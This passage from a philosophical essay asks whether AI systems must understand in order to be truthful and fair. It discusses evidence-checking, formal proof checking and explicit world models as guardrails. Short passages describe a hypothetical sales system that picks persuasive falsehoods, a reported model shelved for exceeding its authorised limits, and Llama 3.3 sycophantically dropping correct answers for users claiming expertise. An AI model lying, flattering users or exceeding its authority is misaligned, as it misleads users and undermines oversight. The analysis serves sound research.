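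*Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* (Goldberg, 2012) also defends a difference between relying on a person and relying on a mere mechanism. The difference matters a great deal for honesty and blame, but less for truthfulness. A friend who carelessly names the wrong president owes an explanation in a way that a faulty thermometer does not. But if a recorded voice announces that the train at platform 2 goes to Leeds, passengers can check whether that is true without asking whether the recording intended anything. Evans and colleagues recommend treating AI the same way, by checking the statement and leaving the system's beliefs aside. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a chatbot's output is testimony, but accept that people can gain knowledge from it.

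So a system that understands nothing can have the truthfulness of an instrument, which is reliability that its users have reason to expect. Users can add understanding of their own. Iizuka gives a simple model of this. Suppose an AI's statements are true with probability a, and the user correctly judges whether a given statement is true with probability b, and believes only those that seem true. The probability that a belief formed in this way is true is

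ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If 60 of a source's 100 statements are true, and a user correctly judges 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones, the user will believe 54 true statements and 4 false ones. About 93% of the statements the user believes are then true. An unreliable source can therefore leave a well-informed user with mostly true beliefs.

But people usually ask about things they don't know. If b is 0.5, the user is only guessing, and the formula gives 0.6, the same as if the user believed everything. Iizuka also doubts that people's habits of judging one another carry over to machines. A person who is making something up may hesitate, and nobody knows whether AI systems give comparable signs. People who unconsciously treat a chatbot as a person may look for the wrong signs.

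### Tasks that nobody fixed in advance

A defender of P3 can reply that people who understood temperature did the work that requires understanding before anyone used the thermometer. They chose the liquid, marked the scale, and built a device that measures only temperature. A chatbot, by contrast, has to work out which question the user is asking.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Malik is quite tall". Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, while the average for boys his age is at most 109. The sentence is true if it compares him with other five-year-olds and false if it compares him with people in general. Even someone who rejects their view of meaning can accept that a chatbot will mislead a parent who asks about Malik's height if it misses the intended comparison.

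Some systems do fail in this way. In tests by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-4o corrected a user's false belief instead of saying whether he held it. A thermometer can't make this mistake because it only measures temperature.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that many hallucinations occur because language models have no stable common ground with their users. Common ground is the set of facts that the people in a conversation take each other to know. If one person says "he will come" and Fred is the only man in sight, both know that "he" means Fred. The common ground also includes what kind of conversation it is. People discussing history expect each other to stick to the truth, while people inventing a fairy tale don't.

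Worden's diagnosis is plausible for misread questions, but it doesn't explain all hallucinations. A model could correctly interpret a request for someone's real birthday and still have no way of finding the date. His claim that language models contain only patterns of words, and no facts, is also too strong, given what interventions on Othello-GPT have shown.

The same reply applies to P4. The association between men and engineering that harms job applicants can help a historian. If a company sells separate tools for hiring and historical research, its designers can choose the norm for each. A general chatbot may get both requests from the same user, so it has to respond to the difference itself.

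An open task also gives users less reason to trust a good track record. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrasts traditional measuring instruments with AI systems. Scientists fix the function of a traditional instrument in advance on physical grounds, while the AI systems learn from data how to turn observations into measurements. A few tests are enough for a thermometer because a simple theory explains why it will also work at temperatures nobody tested. Worden argues that no usable theory of this kind exists for a large neural network. He compares the network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, he says, we know only that it works in those 120 cases.

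That conclusion underrates testing. If the program were wrong on 1% or more of all pairs of numbers, it would pass all of 300 randomly chosen tests less than 5% of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence of a low error rate even without a theory. But the evidence covers only questions drawn in the same way as the tests. People ask chatbots about new events, use new wordings, and sometimes try to make them fail. Worden is right that test results alone can't rule out errors in those cases.

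The reply therefore shows that the designers, the user or the system must have some understanding of the task. The designers of a narrow tool can supply it. With a general chatbot, either the user supplies it by asking very precise questions, or the system has to draw the right inferences from what the user wrote, which at least works like understanding.

### Printing only what the evidence supports

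Another way to do without understanding in the model is to check its answers from outside. Bouyamourn, who proved that language models can always state falsehoods, also proposed a remedy. A system should state only what it has evidence for, or a paraphrase of it. He calls this condition evidential closure, and his procedure for meeting it has three steps:

1. Learn. The developer collects a set of validated sentences, for example from an online encyclopaedia. A program then learns which other sentences mean the same as these and adds them to the set.
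2. Babble. A language model writes an answer in the usual way.
3. Prune. The system compares the answer with the set. If the answer is in the set, the system prints it. Otherwise it prints "I don't know."

The system multiplies the model's probability for a sentence by 1 if the sentence is in the evidence set and by 0 if it isn't. Suppose the set contains "Ankara is the capital of Turkey." The system would print "Turkey's capital is Ankara" and reject "Istanbul is the capital of Turkey", no matter how high a probability the model assigned it.

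It would also reject some true sentences that follow from the evidence. Bouyamourn counts two sentences as synonymous only if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. "Elif was born in Turkey" follows from "Elif was born in Ankara" but is not synonymous with it, since the first would also be true if she had been born in Izmir. The encyclopaedia would have to contain both. He accepts that such a system can output only what it can verify, and he expects collecting enough evidence to be a bigger obstacle than model size.

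If every sentence in the evidence set is true and the paraphrases are correct, everything the system prints is true. The language model doesn't have to understand anything, because it only suggests candidates. But the guarantee assumes that the program in the first step has learned which sentences mean the same, and that every sentence has exactly one meaning. The second assumption often fails in ordinary language. The sentence "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", another example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, can mean that Frank used the briefcase as a weapon or that the boy was carrying it. If that sentence were in the evidence set, the program would have to determine which meaning is intended before it could accept "Frank used a briefcase to hit a boy" as a paraphrase.

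The procedure therefore moves the need for understanding from the program that writes the answers to the program that compares them. A critic who thinks no program can grasp meaning must also reject this remedy. For everyone else, the move is still worthwhile because comparing two sentences is usually easier than answering a question, and researchers can measure how often a program gets the comparison wrong.

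Even an imperfect comparison can remove most errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 900 are supported by the evidence and 100 are false. The checker approves 80% of the supported answers and 5% of the false ones. The system then prints 725 answers, of which 5 are false, so the error rate falls from 10% to 0.7%, but it answers "I don't know" the other 275 times. The result would be worse if the checker tended to miss the errors the model makes, as might happen if both had learned from the same texts.

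Someone also has to decide what goes into the evidence set, and Bouyamourn acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about what counts as evidence in some fields. Evans and colleagues warn that any official method of deciding what is true will make mistakes, and that political interests could capture it for propaganda or censorship.

Checking statements against evidence also does little about bias. "This neighbourhood has more arrests" may be true and well documented, and a faithful paraphrase is just as likely to mislead a reader about who commits crimes. When a program ranks applicants, it makes no statement to check.

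### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics offers a much stronger kind of check. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't, and it can do this without understanding what a number is. A proof that passes is equally good whether it came from a great mathematician or from a system that understood nothing. This is the clearest counterexample to P5, since a simple program outside the model gives us a reason to believe the model's output without trusting the model. Results without formal proofs lack this protection, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths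 papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that they could contain errors.

The checker certifies that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem people care about. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved in nearly three centuries. She mistakenly writes the condition as "greater than 2 and less than 2". No number meets this condition, so the statement has no exceptions, and the checker will accept a one-line proof.

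Real mismatches are harder to spot. In Lean, when 3 and 5 are treated as natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, because the natural numbers don't include negative ones. A theorem with a minus sign can therefore mean something different in Lean from what it means in a textbook. Advanced theorems also rely on long chains of definitions, and an error in any of them changes what the theorem means.

The checker still greatly reduces the reader's work. The statement may take a page while the proof takes hundreds, and a person needs to understand only the statement and its definitions. This helps with a problem Evans and colleagues foresee, in which people may have to judge claims far beyond their own knowledge, like a hunter-gatherer told that birds evolved from dinosaurs. But the claim about birds has no formal proof, and neither does the claim that Ankara is the capital of Turkey.

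A similar gap appears when someone tries to certify fairness. A programmer could prove that a program for ranking applicants never reads the box marked "sex", and a computer could check the proof. The proof wouldn't show that the program is fair to women, because other entries on the form can reveal an applicant's sex. Someone who knows which entries reveal it has to judge whether the programmer proved the right thing.

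### The liar and the bigot

The cases so far concern whether a system must understand to be truthful and fair. People who recommend world models as a cure for false and biased output assume the converse, that understanding would be enough.

A successful liar usually needs a better world model than an honest person. He has to know the truth to avoid it, and he has to know what his victim believes, wants to hear and can check. Evans and colleagues define a lie by an AI system as a falsehood selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. This definition does not require an intention to deceive. For example, a system that sells products might choose the sentences most likely to lead to a sale. If it learned more about its customers, it would get better at finding falsehoods that persuade them to buy.

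A bigot can be well informed too. A landlord may know that an applicant has a steady income and excellent references, and that members of her ethnic group pay their rent as reliably as anyone else, and still refuse her because he dislikes the group. No further fact about her or her group would change his decision. Better information might change the mind of a landlord who refused her because he wrongly believed that the group didn't pay. A world model can therefore remove a bias that depends on a factual mistake, but not one that depends on what someone wants.

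Recent AI systems provide some evidence that a competent system can still behave badly. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had thought the model good enough to plan a public release, so the problem was hardly a general lack of ability. But exceeding one's authority is different from lying, and the reported reason doesn't show whether the model misunderstood its limits or ignored them.

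Evidence about models that tell users what they want to hear bears more directly on honesty. When Llama 3.3 70B abandoned its own answers to science questions to agree with users who claimed expertise, Ying and colleagues' broadest probe could still separate true from false. More knowledge of science would not obviously have helped, because the model's activity already contained information about which answer was right. If people reward a model for answers they like, knowing what a user believes helps it win approval, whether or not the belief is true.

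### Whether an explicit world model would be unbiased

Some critics propose giving language models an explicit world model that developers build separately and can inspect. Worden discusses using it as a guardrail. The language model suggests an answer or action, the world model predicts the consequences, and the system blocks anything that would do harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a version in which the world model assigns probabilities to several theories of how things work, so that it doesn't rely too early on one that may be wrong.

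The guardrail has to model people as well as physical objects, because the harm from bad advice about a marriage or a loan depends on how people react. Worden considers this a daunting problem. Physicists can state the limits within which Newton's mechanics gives precise predictions, but theories in history, psychology and economics have vaguer limits and often imply that human behaviour is unpredictable. He suggests that a guardrail should allow for this by assigning broad ranges of probability, which would lead it to block more actions.

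This kind of caution can itself create bias. Suppose a lender has many records about Blues and few about Greens. The range of likely outcomes will be wider for a Green applicant, so a system that blocks uncertain loans will turn down Greens more often, even if they would repay as often as Blues.

*The Mouth Is Not the Brain* (Niimi, 2026) gives a small example of an explicit world model learned from human records. The world model is a network trained on data from about 53,000 Amazon smartphone reviews, including each phone's brand, price range and rating. A second network passed the world model's internal state to GPT-2, whose weights stayed fixed, and GPT-2 wrote a review from it. GPT-2 predicted the text of real reviews better with the world model (a loss of 3.32) than with the data alone (3.52).

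The network assigns each combination of attributes an energy, which is low for combinations that resemble the training data. In its simplest form, with visible attributes v and hidden units h, the energy is

E(v, h) = −vᵀWh − bᵀv − cᵀh

Training adjusts the numbers W, b and c. When Niimi changed the price of mid-range Apple phones to the cheapest level, the average energy rose by 7.4%. The same change lowered it by 1.0% for phones from minor brands. The network had learned that cheap phones are unusual for Apple but not for minor brands.

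This is a fact about the market, and nobody is harmed if a program learns it. But the same method applied to hospital staff records would give a male nurse a higher energy than a female nurse, for the same reason. Energy measures how unusual a combination is, and the formula does not distinguish unusual combinations from impossible or unacceptable ones. Making the world model explicit does not remove the difficulty Resnik raised about language models, because in both cases training rewards a close match with the records.

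A good model of the market does not make the reviews truthful either. In one review, the system wrote that it had no issues with battery life, although it has never owned a phone.

Builders of a social world model could choose better records. A survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime doesn't depend on where the police patrol, so comparing it with arrest records can reveal some of the distortion. But people still design the survey and decide what counts as a crime, and respondents may not answer truthfully. There is no physical standard for checking measurements of how aggressive or trustworthy a group of people is, as there is for checking a thermometer against the melting point of ice.

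A guardrail also needs norms, because it can't block harm until someone has defined harm. Even a perfect forecast of how many Greens would lose their homes under each lending rule wouldn't include that definition.

An explicit model could still make a bias easier to find. Worden wants developers to build world models with conventional software rather than neural networks, so that people can understand and test them. If such a model treated every arrest as a crime, a critic could point to the rule responsible, and a programmer could change it without retraining anything.
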